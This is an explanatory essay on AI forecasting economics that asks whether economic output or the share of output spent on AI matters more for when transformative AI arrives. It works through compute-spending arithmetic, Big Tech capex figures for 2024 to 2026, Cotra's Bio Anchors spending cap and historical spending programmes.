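# Economic Growth and AI Investment: Whether Output or the Share Spent on AI Sets the Arrival of Transformative AI

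## What the question is and the economics it needs

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the economy would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Many forecasts of its arrival start from spending, because AI systems become more capable as companies and governments pay for more chips, data centres and researchers. How much they can spend depends on the size of the economy and the fraction of it that goes to AI, so a forecaster has to ask which of the two affects the arrival date more. A recession and a loss of faith in AI would both cut spending, but by different amounts and for different lengths of time. The question also matters for safety. In 2013, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether slower economic growth would give the world a better chance of handling AI well.

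### From output to capability

Forecasting models of this kind share a chain of causes. *Output* is the value of the goods and services that an economy produces in a year, measured as GDP for a country and gross world product for the world. The *AI share* is the fraction of that output spent on AI, and output times the share gives *AI spending*. This spending buys *compute*, the computing operations that developers use to train, test and run AI systems, and it pays researchers, who find better algorithms. More compute and better algorithms raise capability. The *arrival date* is the year in which capability crosses the threshold that the forecaster has chosen.

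In *GATE* (2025), a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, separate modules turn investment into computing resources, those resources into automation of work, and automation into output. The economy then reinvests part of that output in AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, draw much the same loop as a graph. They point out that "output" can be the revenue of a single AI company as well as the GDP of a country, since a company that earns more can buy more chips whatever the national economy is doing. A figure for the AI share therefore means little without knowing which spending it counts and whose output that spending is divided by.

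Compute has a central place in these models because it can stand in for something much harder to measure. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI, as Epoch AI explains in a guide to it, treats compute as a key bottleneck and so as a proxy for the date. But algorithms improve too, and a count of raw operations misses that. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy therefore uses *effective compute*, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If one operation with 2025 algorithms does the work of ten with 2020 algorithms, it counts as ten. For the largest training run, this gives:

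effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

The middle term is *price-performance*, the amount of computation a dollar buys. Davidson's best guess, which he considers highly uncertain, is that AI able to perform all cognitive tasks would need about 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. Epoch's team uses the same measure, "effective compute", in *GATE* and acknowledges that it reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension and leaves out data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses "effective compute" to mean the research work that AI systems can do on a given stock of chips, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

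### Spending equals output times the share

Write *I* for AI spending, *s* for the AI share and *Y* for output. Then, by definition:

*I* = *s* × *Y*

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, ln *I* = ln *s* + ln *Y*, and differentiating with respect to time gives a rule about growth:

growth of *I* = growth of *s* + growth of *Y*

Adding the growth rates is exact when they are continuously compounded. With ordinary yearly percentages, the growth factors must be multiplied instead, and adding the percentages is a good approximation only when both are small. Davidson's 2023 model applies the rule directly, so if GDP growth rises from 3 to 7 per cent, spending on the largest training run grows 4 percentage points faster. The rule also implies that a constant share of a growing total grows. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) gives an example with compute instead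 of money, in which a developer's stock of compute doubles every six months and so does a fixed 5 per cent share of it.

Take an invented economy with an output of 100 units, of which 1 per cent goes to AI. Over the next year the share rises to 2 per cent and output grows by 3 per cent, so AI spending goes from 1 unit to 2.06. Suppose the share then stays at 2 per cent while output keeps growing by 3 per cent a year.

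| Year | Output | AI share | AI spending | Part of the growth since year 0 due to the share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 1% | 1.00 | – |
| 1 | 103 | 2% | 2.06 | 96% |
| 10 | 134 | 2% | 2.69 | 70% |
| 24 | 203 | 2% | 4.07 | 49% |
| 50 | 438 | 2% | 8.77 | 32% |

(The last column compares logarithms, so that the parts add up to the whole.)

In the first year, the increase in the share spent on AI accounts for nearly all the growth in AI spending. Output growth alone would have taken more than 23 years to double spending. But the share doubled only once, while output kept growing, and by year 24 the two have contributed about equally. Which factor matters more therefore depends on the period considered.

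The share of output spent on AI can rise quickly because AI starts as a small part of the economy and people only have to move money from other uses. But the share cannot exceed 100 per cent. An economy that spends 1 per cent on AI can double its share six times, to 64 per cent, but not a seventh time. Any realistic ceiling is lower, since people also need food and housing. Output usually rises slowly, because an economy needs more workers, more machines or better technology to produce more, but there is no arithmetic limit on how many times it can double. Davidson's 2023 model includes both kinds of change. After investors recognise AI's potential, the fraction of the world's computing that goes to the largest training run roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap, after which it adds nothing to growth.

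### Elasticity

An *elasticity* is the percentage change in one quantity that a 1 per cent change in another causes, with everything else constant. If the pace of AI research has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to compute, 1 per cent more compute makes research about 0.5 per cent faster. For large changes, the elasticity is an exponent, so four times the compute gives 4^0.5 = 2 times the pace, the example in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

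That paper assumes its value of 0.5. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) instead estimates 0.2 for compute and 0.8 for labour by fitting a standard production function to five decades of AI research output. With those values, doubling compute raises research output by about 15 per cent, while doubling labour raises it by about 74 per cent. The paper still attributes most of the progress in AI to the falling cost of computing, because compute grew so much more than the number of researchers did. The fit is uncertain because nobody has a good estimate of what fraction of the world's computing went to AI research over those decades. But the difference between 0.2 and 0.5 is large enough to change a forecast. A tenfold increase in research compute makes research 1.6 times as fast at 0.2 and 3.2 times as fast at 0.5.

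Elasticities multiply along a chain, as Cunningham and colleagues show. In *I* = *sY*, spending has an elasticity of exactly 1 with respect to both output and the share. If all the extra money goes on compute at a constant price, and research has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to compute, then a 1 per cent rise in either output or the share makes research 0.5 per cent faster. A 1 per cent rise in the share means, for example, going from 1 per cent of output to 1.01 per cent. Equal percentage changes in output and the share therefore have the same effect, but the two differ in how far and how fast they can move.

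Prices complicate this a little. Cunningham and colleagues measure research input as spending adjusted for the prices of what it buys. When output grows because workers become more productive, wages tend to rise too, so a research payroll that grows in line with GDP may not pay for any more researchers. Spending on chips would still buy more of them if chip prices don't rise with wages. A sudden increase in the share spent on AI can also raise prices, by bidding up the salaries of the few people with the right skills.

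### Ideas get harder to find

One result from growth theory tells a forecaster what happens to progress when research input grows, and what happens when it stops growing. In the early 1990s several economic models implied that a larger research effort would make growth permanently faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicted this, and proposed a modified model. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, writes its central equation as:

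Ȧ/A = R^λ / A^β

Here A is the level of technology, Ȧ/A is its proportional growth per year, and R is research input, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ is the elasticity of progress with respect to research input. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a research team of constant size would improve technology by the same percentage every year for ever. With β above zero, each advance makes the next one more expensive, and the same team produces less and less growth. For growth to hold steady, R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β, which means:

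growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of R

Computer chips are the standard case. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. An 18-fold increase over about fifty years means the number of researchers grew by about 6 per cent a year, while chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year over the whole period. Dividing 6 by 35 gives 0.17, close to the β of 0.2 that Jones gives for chips (with λ equal to 1). Chips are a favourable case, since β is about 3 for the US economy as a whole and 6 or 7 for corn and soybean yields. Davidson's 2023 model uses a similar relation for hardware, in which each doubling of cumulative research spending brings about five doublings of price-performance. For AI software he estimates only about 1.25 doublings, and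 he calls the spending data behind that estimate shaky.

Suppose a country doubles the share of output that it spends on research and then holds it there. With λ equal to 1, technology at first improves twice as fast. The extra growth then fades as ideas get harder to find, leaving technology at a higher level but growing at the old rate. Jones's formula gives the extra growth a half-life of about six years for a technology like chips, and 14 years for an economy with a β of 3 and long-run technology growth of 1 per cent. The pace can be sustained only if the research input keeps growing. Since the share cannot grow for ever, that growth must eventually come from the size of the economy or the population.

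The long run can take decades to arrive, though. US income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1950. Jones attributes 0.7 points of this to a rising fraction of people doing research and only 0.3 points to population growth, even though population is the sole source of lasting growth in his model. The split is rough, because he assumes the strength of returns to research and infers the rise in the research fraction from what is left over. Still, a bounded share contributed more to growth than an unbounded total for seven decades, which is longer than the horizon of most AI forecasts.

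### Which threshold counts as transformative

Most of this literature uses "transformative AI" in the sense Holden Karnofsky introduced. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) described it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition conveys the scale of the change but doesn't specify a quantity that a model can calculate, so forecasters have replaced it with more precise tests.

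Some of these tests refer to capability. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) requires machines that can perform every economically valuable task better than humans, without human help. Davidson's 2023 report requires only AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks at the level of a human professional. The first test includes physical work such as plumbing and Davidson's does not, so the same spending forecast can give two different arrival dates.

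Other definitions of transformative AI refer to economic growth. Davidson (2021) reports in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that Cotra used the term for AI that makes gross world product grow by roughly 20 to 30 per cent a year, about ten times the present rate. At 20 per cent, the world economy doubles in less than four years. Davidson uses "explosive growth" only for growth above 30 per cent.

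A growth test uses data that statisticians already collect, but it defines the arrival date by growth in output when the forecaster is asking whether growth in output brings that date nearer. In Davidson's extreme case, strong reasons to expect growth of about 3 per cent a year until 2100 would rule out transformative AI this century. The AI share could rise to any level in such a forecast without changing the answer. The question is only partly circular, because models in which AI itself raises output, such as models of explosive growth, can produce fast growth rather than rule it out by assumption. GDP may also respond late to AI. In his 2023 report, Davidson considers a measure based on growth but prefers one based on tasks, since bottlenecks could hold GDP back while capabilities rise rapidly. He weights the tasks by their economic value in 2020, so that later growth cannot shift the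 threshold. A capability threshold like this is safer for comparing output with the AI share, with the effect on GDP treated as a separate result.

A forecaster can then choose the threshold and specify which spending and whose output the share refers to. The next step is to estimate today's share, project it up to a ceiling, and project output separately. Using price-performance and the efficiency of algorithms, the forecaster converts the resulting spending into effective compute and finds the year effective compute crosses the threshold. Changing the paths of output and the share one at a time shows which moves that year more. The forecaster can then rerun the forecast, letting investors respond to what AI achieves or is expected to achieve and letting AI raise output.

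## Measuring how much of output goes to AI

To estimate AI's current share of output, a forecaster has to choose which spending to count and whose output to divide it by. The spending can be as narrow as the cost of training one released model or as broad as everything companies spend on AI, including salaries. The output can be that of the United States or the world. For 2024, the choice of spending alone changes the estimated share of US output by a factor of about 500.

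### Which spending to count

The narrowest measure is the cost of the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. Davidson's model uses spending on the largest such run. But developers also pay for experiments, artificial training data and training models they never release. Epoch AI estimated how much OpenAI spent on both in 2024. According to press reports of documents OpenAI showed to investors, the company spent $3 billion on training compute and recorded another $1 billion as one year's part of a research compute cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed two years, which makes the full cost of research compute $2 billion and the total for research and development (R&D) $5 billion. OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion on inference, or running finished models for users.

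Epoch then estimated the cost of the final runs from the number of chips, the hours they ran and the hourly rent. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For example, a cluster of 65,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $375 million. Epoch estimated a total of about $500 million for all the models released in the period, or 10 per cent of R&D compute spending. The share is approximate because the investor documents date from September 2024 and contain projections for the last quarter.

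*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) repeats the exercise for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took 22.6 per cent of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 per cent at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without that family of models, the figure falls to about 12 per cent. The sample is small, but the three companies' R&D compute budgets ranged from $141 million to $5 billion, and all three spent most of the money on other work. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending.

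A forecaster can use these ratios to convert R&D compute spending into spending on final runs, but the ratios may not stay constant. OpenAI used to raise training compute about 100-fold with each whole-number generation of GPT, yet GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's total compute commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion in 2025, up from $6.8 billion in 2024. A series tracking the training compute of OpenAI's latest flagship model would therefore have fallen while the company's total compute spending more than doubled.

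Capital spending, or capex, is a much wider measure. It covers assets that last for more than a year, such as buildings and servers. The four largest spenders on data centres, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, report their capex every quarter. They spent about $250 billion in 2024, based on the tally in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Some of this paid for ordinary cloud services, and some for inference. Capex also comes before the computing it pays for. Google expects its servers to last six years, so when capex is rising quickly, it exceeds the cost of the compute in use.

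The widest measure adds salaries, electricity and the spending of every smaller company. It would suit models in which researchers are a separate input, but the data are poor. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) identifies staff and compute as AI developers' largest costs. It also notes that Google and Meta do not publish separate accounts for their AI units, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are private companies. The nearest official category is US investment in information-processing equipment and software, which the paper puts at about 4 per cent of GDP. That category includes office laptops and accounting software, so it is far too broad to be an AI share.

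| Spending counted, 2024 | Amount | Share of US output | Share of world output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's final training runs | $0.5 billion | 0.002% | 0.0004% |
| OpenAI's R&D compute | $5 billion | 0.017% | 0.004% |
| OpenAI's R&D compute and inference | $6.8 billion | 0.023% | 0.006% |
| Capex of the four companies | $250 billion | 0.85% | 0.22% |

(These shares take US output as $29.3 trillion and world output as 3.8 times that, a rough ratio at market exchange rates.)

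Part of the gap exists because the table compares one developer with four owners of data centres. But even ten developers with OpenAI's budget would have spent only $5 billion on final runs, one-fiftieth of the four companies' capex. The choice of spending measure also affects how much room for growth a forecast appears to have. A share of 0.002 per cent can double almost nine times before it reaches 1 per cent, while a share of 0.85 per cent cannot double without passing it. A ceiling on the share therefore has to cover the same kind of spending as the starting value.

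### Whose output to divide by

Analysts often divide the four companies' capex by US GDP, since the companies are American and the US publishes GDP every quarter. But the companies report their worldwide spending. When Microsoft announced about $80 billion of data-centre investment for its 2025 financial year, its president said more than half would be in the United States. Carpinelli and colleagues report that most estimates put roughly half of the world's data-centre capacity in the country. If half of the four companies' capex also goes to American sites, dividing all of it by US GDP gives twice the actual share of US output spent on building those sites. Readers can spot this error by checking whether a ratio compares spending from company reports with a single country's output. The ratio can still show how fast spending is growing relative to the US economy.

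The four companies' accounts cover their operations worldwide, so world output is a suitable denominator. The spending should then be global too, but the four companies' capex leaves out Oracle, SpaceX and the large Chinese cloud companies. Dividing it by world output therefore probably understates the share of world output that goes to data-centre investment, although the capex also includes spending on ordinary cloud services, which raises the figure.

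A third possibility is the output of the countries whose savings pay for the data centres. The four companies used to pay for construction largely out of their own profits, but this is becoming harder. By Fitzgerald's count, their combined free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. The four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Investors in any country can buy such bonds.

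The United States invests more than it saves, and the current-account deficit measures the difference. An official release reposted by Accounting Support (2026) put the deficit at $190.7 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, or 2.4 per cent of GDP. At that rate, the annual deficit would be about $760 billion, slightly more than the four companies plan to spend in 2026. The foreign savings that cover the gap may finance the government or housing rather than data centres. Still, US output alone understates the resources the companies can draw on, and world output overstates them because many countries' savings stay at home. Balance-of-payments statistics do not link a data centre to particular savers, so a practical approach is to calculate AI's share of both US and world output and treat the results as a range.

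### Spending in 2025 and 2026

The Financial Times counted about $410 billion in capex by the four companies in 2025 and about $725 billion planned for 2026, a rise of 77 per cent. Tom's Hardware reported the count after the first-quarter earnings of 2026. Fitzgerald's tally shows that the companies' guidance has changed during the year.

| Capex guidance for 2026, $ billion | January | July | October |
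| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) gives a rounder and slightly higher total of $750 billion. By the end of September the companies had spent over $515 billion, including $210 billion in the third quarter. If they spend the same amount in the fourth quarter, they will finish the year at about $725 billion. Individual companies' plans are less certain. Meta spent $35 billion in the third quarter and would need to spend at least $49 billion in the fourth to reach the bottom of its planned range. Microsoft lowered its figure because suppliers delivered capacity late.

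US output averaged $30.8 trillion in 2025, about 5 per cent more than in 2024, based on the quarterly figures in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* (2025) and JEC Republicans' *Q4 2025 GDP Update* (2026). These figures are in current dollars, which is right for calculating a share because the spending is in current dollars too. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, reports in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) that current-dollar output grew at an annual rate of 6.2 per cent in the third quarter. If output again grows by about 5 per cent for 2026 as a whole, it will be $32.3 trillion.

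The four companies' capex therefore rises from 0.85 per cent of US output in 2024 to 1.3 per cent in 2025 and about 2.2 per cent in 2026. As a share of world output, the figures are roughly 0.2, 0.35 and 0.6 per cent. Revisions to GDP hardly affect these shares. The BEA's latest estimate raised third-quarter growth from 5.6 to 6.2 per cent at an annual rate, which raises the level of output by only about 0.15 per cent.

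### How much of the rise came from output

The logarithmic rule from the previous section separates the effect of output from the effect of the share spent on AI. Capex of $725 billion is 1.77 times $410 billion, a ratio whose logarithm is 0.571. Output is 1.05 times its 2025 level, a ratio whose logarithm is 0.049. Dividing 0.049 by 0.571 gives 0.085, so output accounts for about 8.5 per cent of the rise in capex, and the share spent on AI accounts for the rest. If output had grown by 6.2 per cent over the whole year, it would account for about 11 per cent.

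| Spending and period | Spending multiplied by | Output multiplied by | Part due to output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four companies' capex, 2025 to 2026 | 1.77 | 1.05 | 9% |
| Four companies' capex, 2024 to 2026 | 2.9 | 1.10 | 9% |
| Four companies' capex, average of 2014–2023 to 2026 | about 9 | about 1.55 | about 20% |
| OpenAI's compute budget, 2025 to 2026 | about 3 | 1.05 | 4% |

The third row is a rough calculation. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' capex over their whole history at just over $2 trillion. Subtracting what they have spent since the start of 2024 leaves about $825 billion, or some $80 billion a year if they spent nearly all of it in the decade from 2014 to 2023. The row assumes that output grew by 6 per cent a year over the seven and a half years from the middle of that decade to the middle of 2026. Output then accounts for about a fifth of the rise, which is more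 than over the shorter period, and the share accounts for the rest.

Output matters less when spending is measured more narrowly, as the row for OpenAI shows. The same is probably true of the AI part of the four companies' capex. Ordinary cloud services and warehouses made up more of the total a few years ago, so the AI part must have grown faster than the total.

About half of output's contribution comes from inflation. Real US output grew by only 2.1 per cent in 2025, according to BEA (2026). If real growth is similar in 2026 and the same price index deflates both output and capex, output accounts for about 4 per cent of the latest rise instead of 9. The lower figure is the appropriate one for forecasts in constant dollars.

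The decomposition is arithmetic and doesn't identify causes. Data-centre construction is part of GDP, so some of the growth credited to output came from AI spending. A recession could also lead companies to cut the share of output spent on AI, in which case these percentages understate how much output matters.

### How national accounts record AI investment

The BEA counts spending as investment when a business buys or creates something that it will use in production for more than a year. It sorts business investment into structures, equipment and intellectual property, as The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* explains. The shell of a data centre is a structure and the servers inside it are equipment. Training a new model is R&D, which the BEA treats as investment in intellectual property even though companies usually deduct it as a running cost. A consumer's chatbot subscription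 is consumption. When a car maker pays for AI to help run its factory, the payment is an intermediate input, and it enters GDP only through the value of the cars.

The official category that looks most relevant, data-centre construction, therefore leaves out most of the spending. It covers buildings and built-in equipment such as cooling systems, whereas about 65 per cent of Google's investment in technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking. The equipment figures may also be incomplete. The Overshoot estimated in 2025 that US GDP would be about 0.4 per cent (some $120 billion a year) higher if the statistics fully captured the capex of the four companies and Oracle. One possible reason, according to Carpinelli and colleagues, is that statisticians record some AI servers as intermediate inputs instead of lasting equipment. Neither source establishes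 how much is missing.

Imports cause a different problem. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports from total spending. If an American company buys a server assembled in Mexico for $3 million, investment and imports both rise by $3 million, and the purchase adds nothing to US GDP. Carpinelli and colleagues found that technology investment contributed more than 1 percentage point to annualised US growth in the first quarter of 2025 before they subtracted technology imports, and almost 0.3 points afterwards. Over the first nine months of the year, the contribution after subtracting imports averaged around a fifth of GDP growth. They contrast this with the economist Jason Furman's observation that information-processing equipment and software made up 92 per cent of the increase in US demand in the first half of the year. Demand includes imported goods, so reading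 the 92 per cent as a share of GDP growth overstates AI's contribution several times over.

The AI share should include imported servers, because the buyer pays for them and can use them to train models no matter where they were built. Subtracting imports makes sense when measuring how much AI investment adds to domestic output, but it understates how much compute the spending buys.

### Other errors in published figures

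Some published estimates of AI's share of output include planned spending as if it had already happened. The venture investor Tunguz lists AI infrastructure spending of $500 billion for 2024, or 1.6 per cent of GDP, in a table that compares it with railways and other large programmes. The four companies' total capex that year was about half as much. He cites company guidance for 2024 and 2025 as a source, and $500 billion is 1.6 per cent of output in 2025 but 1.7 per cent in 2024. This kind of mistake can be found by comparing a past year's figure with the companies' reported capex. Counting long-term contracts as current spending can cause larger errors. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, more than four times its capex guidance for the year, and it will pay that money over many years.

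Other figures overstate AI spending by counting all of a company's capex. Amazon's capex, for example, includes warehouses. Its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 65 per cent, although Fitzgerald gives 73. Excluding the rest of Amazon's capex lowers the four companies' total for the quarter by 13 per cent. The remaining total still includes conventional cloud computing, which Carpinelli and colleagues think brings in most of the cloud companies' revenue. Its share of new investment is probably smaller than its share of revenue, since Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon all describe most or nearly all of their recent capex as going to data centres and AI infrastructure. An "AI" total that matches a company's entire capex probably includes spending on other things.

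Double counting can inflate a total much more. Carpinelli and colleagues give approximate prices for a rack of 72 advanced Nvidia chips. The server rack costs about $3 million, and the cloud company spends $4.5 million in total, including the building, power and cooling. AI developers then rent the equivalent capacity for at least $6.6 million a year at quoted prices. Adding the hardware seller's revenue, the cloud company's capex and a year of the developer's rent gives $14.1 million for a facility that cost $4.5 million to build. The first two figures both include the server, and the rent repays the cloud company's investment. A forecaster can avoid this by counting either the owners' capex or the users' compute bills. Capex measures how fast companies are adding capacity, while compute bills are closer to what developers spend on AI research in a given year.

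## Judging how far the share can rise

Between 2025 and 2026, the combined capex of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta grew by 69 per cent as a share of US output. At that pace, it would exceed all US output in 2034. A forecast therefore needs a ceiling on the share and an assumption about how quickly spending approaches it. Once the share stops rising, AI spending can grow only if output does.

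### The Bio Anchors spending rule

The best-known ceiling comes from Cotra's 2020 report, nicknamed "Bio Anchors" because it estimates the compute that transformative AI needs from biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs. Her rule covers the compute cost of one training run, the most expensive in the world. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes the relevant passages. Cotra assumed a cost of $1 billion in 2025, in 2020 dollars, doubling about every two years until it reached 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest economy. She assumed that this GDP would grow by 3 per cent a year. In any year *t*:

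cost of the largest run = the smaller of $1 billion × 2^((*t* − 2025)/2) and 1% of GDP

Cotra worked backwards from 2040 to estimate how quickly spending on a training run would double. Large technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and had market values near $1 trillion. She guessed that a company could borrow 10 to 50 per cent of its market value for a project as promising as transformative AI, and that by 2040 it could spend hundreds of billions of dollars. She estimated that a whole project costs 2 to 10 times as much as its final training run, so she put the cost of that run at $100 billion. Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in the 15 years to 2040 takes a doubling every 2.3 years, which she rounded to two.

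US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020. At 3 per cent annual growth, it reaches $24.3 trillion in 2025, which makes the cap $243 billion, or 243 times the cost of the largest run. From then on, spending grows by 41 per cent a year, doubling every two years, while the cap grows by 3 per cent. The logarithmic gap between them starts at ln 243 = 5.49 and closes by 0.347 − 0.030 = 0.317 a year, so spending reaches the cap after 5.49/0.317 = 17.3 years, in 2042, at about $400 billion. If spending doubles every 2.3 years, it reaches the cap in 2045. If it doubles every 2.5 years, the value in Hadshar's comparison, it does so in 2047.

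GDP has no effect on spending in this rule until the cap binds, which happens in 2041 if the economy grows by 1 per cent a year and in 2043 if it grows by 5 per cent. The largest run costs $32 billion in 2035 at either growth rate, though slower growth makes that a larger share of output. Growth hardly matters before the 2040s because Cotra set the path of spending in dollars, so a forecaster who gets this result from the rule has learned nothing about the economy.

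### What the largest runs cost now

The $1 billion training run that Cotra forecast for 2025 would be about $1.2 billion in 2025 prices. The closest match among known models is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Its final training run cost about $375 million, according to the estimate in the previous section. Epoch's lowest assumptions about chips, days and rent give $130 million, and its highest give $1.2 billion. Cotra's figure was therefore probably about three times too high, though it is just within the range. In 2022, a fall in technology shares had already led her to think a billion-dollar run by 2025 was less likely.

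For 2026 the rule gives $1.4 billion, or roughly $1.75 billion in current prices. In 2024 OpenAI spent about 7 per cent of its total compute budget on final runs. If it spent the same fraction in 2026, $3.7 billion of its $50 billion commitment for that year would go to final runs, and the largest could cost more than the rule predicts. But the fraction may have fallen, since GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

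Forecasters who expected slower growth in spending did much worse. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament, the XPT, in which just over 30 "superforecasters", generalists with strong records, predicted the cost of the largest AI experiment. Their median was $35 million for 2024, doubling every 8.4 years until 2050, which implies about $300 million in 2050. GPT-4.5 probably cost about that much 25 years earlier. According to Hadshar, many of the forecasters took current costs and applied a modest multiplier. Cotra's model gives different dates with her inputs than with theirs, and the doubling time of spending was the largest single cause of the difference.

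Cotra's $1 billion is for a single training run, so it is not comparable with the price of a data centre. Epoch AI estimates that the second phase of Colossus, a cluster owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. If the chips last four years, a run of 100 days uses up about 7 per cent of their life, so it costs some $700 million. The four companies' capex is even less comparable with Cotra's figure. It has already passed 2 per cent of US output, but that does not mean that spending on a single run has exceeded her cap of 1 per cent.

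### Ceilings in other models

The Direct Approach model, which Epoch AI published in 2023, also caps the cost of one training run, but as a fraction of world output. Its 80 per cent confidence interval for the cap runs from 0.0137 to 1.46 per cent, or from $16 billion to $1.7 trillion at 2023 output. This hundredfold range reflects how uncertain the modellers were. The median is 0.14 per cent, or $165 billion. Cotra's 1 per cent of US GDP is about 0.26 per cent of world output, almost twice that median. If she had used 1 per cent of world output instead, her cap would bind in 2046 or 2047 rather than 2042.

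In the Direct Approach model, spending slows gradually as it nears the limit. If *T* is what spending would be on its past trend and *L* is the limit, then:

actual spending = *L* × (1 − e^(−*T*/*L*))

Because *L* is a fixed fraction of output, output affects spending even before spending reaches the limit. The last column below shows how much spending rises if output is 1 per cent higher, calculated by differentiating the formula.

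| Trend spending relative to the limit | Actual spending relative to the limit | Effect of 1% more output on spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.05% |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.42% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.84% |

Output has almost no effect while spending is far below the limit, as in Cotra's rule, but its effect rises towards one for one as spending approaches the limit. Two forecasters who assume the same limit can therefore disagree about how much output matters because one applies the limit abruptly and the other gradually.

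The models also differ in how fast they assume spending will grow. Epoch assumed that spending on the largest run would start at $61 million in 2023 and grow by 146 to 246 per cent a year, roughly tripling each year. At the middle of that range, the trend reaches the median limit in about 2030. The technical appendix still contains an older assumption of about 63 per cent a year, so anyone who reuses this model should check which numbers they have. The faster rate fits Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, where the cost of training grew about threefold a year between 2009 and mid-2022. At that pace, spending on the largest run would rise from GPT-4.5's $375 million to 1 per cent of US GDP in about six years.

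Other researchers doubt that companies would keep up such a pace without results to justify it. Lennart Heim, a compute governance specialist, told Fortune (2024) that "the capabilities need to be quite good" before anyone spends 1 per cent of GDP on one run. In his view, then, the ceiling depends on what earlier models achieve. *GATE* allows investment to rise above 10 per cent of world output when expected returns are high enough.

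### What earlier programmes support

Cotra justified her cap with two government programmes. By her figures, the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb cost a total of 1.7 per cent of a year's GDP over five years, or an average of 0.34 per cent a year. The Apollo programme to land people on the Moon cost a total of 3.6 per cent over its four peak years, or an average of 0.9 per cent a year. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, found that each programme peaked at 0.4 per cent of GDP. Cotra's Apollo average is closer to the whole budget of the space agency NASA, which Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, put at about 0.8 per cent of GDP at its peak.

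A second mismatch is that the government's figures cover entire programmes, while Cotra's cap covers one training run. She puts the cost of a whole project at 2 to 10 times that of the run, so a run that costs 1 per cent of GDP implies a project that costs 2 to 10 per cent. If the whole project can take only 0.4 per cent of GDP, as the Manhattan Project did, the run can take at most 0.04 to 0.2 per cent.

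| Programme | Peak share of national output | Who paid | How long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% | US government | 5 years |
| Apollo | 0.4% | US government | 14 years |
| US telecoms boom | 1% | Companies and their investors | Peak in 2000 |
| US railways | 6% | Companies, with heavy borrowing | Repeated booms |
| British Railway Mania | 7–10% | Individual investors | About 5 years |
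| US defence in the Second World War | Over 40% | US government | 2 years above 40% |

The Manhattan Project and Apollo show what a government will pay for one goal when it expects no commercial return. Congress gave the War Department what Stine calls essentially a "blank check" for the bomb, and the cost reached $2.2 billion against an original estimate of $148 million. Funding for both programmes rose and then fell quickly. They are reasonable guides to spending on a state-run AI project, and Berg and Ho convert their peak funding into about $122 billion and $244 billion a year for such a project. But they don't set a ceiling on all AI investment, because the four companies' capex already takes up a share of output more than five times the Manhattan Project's.

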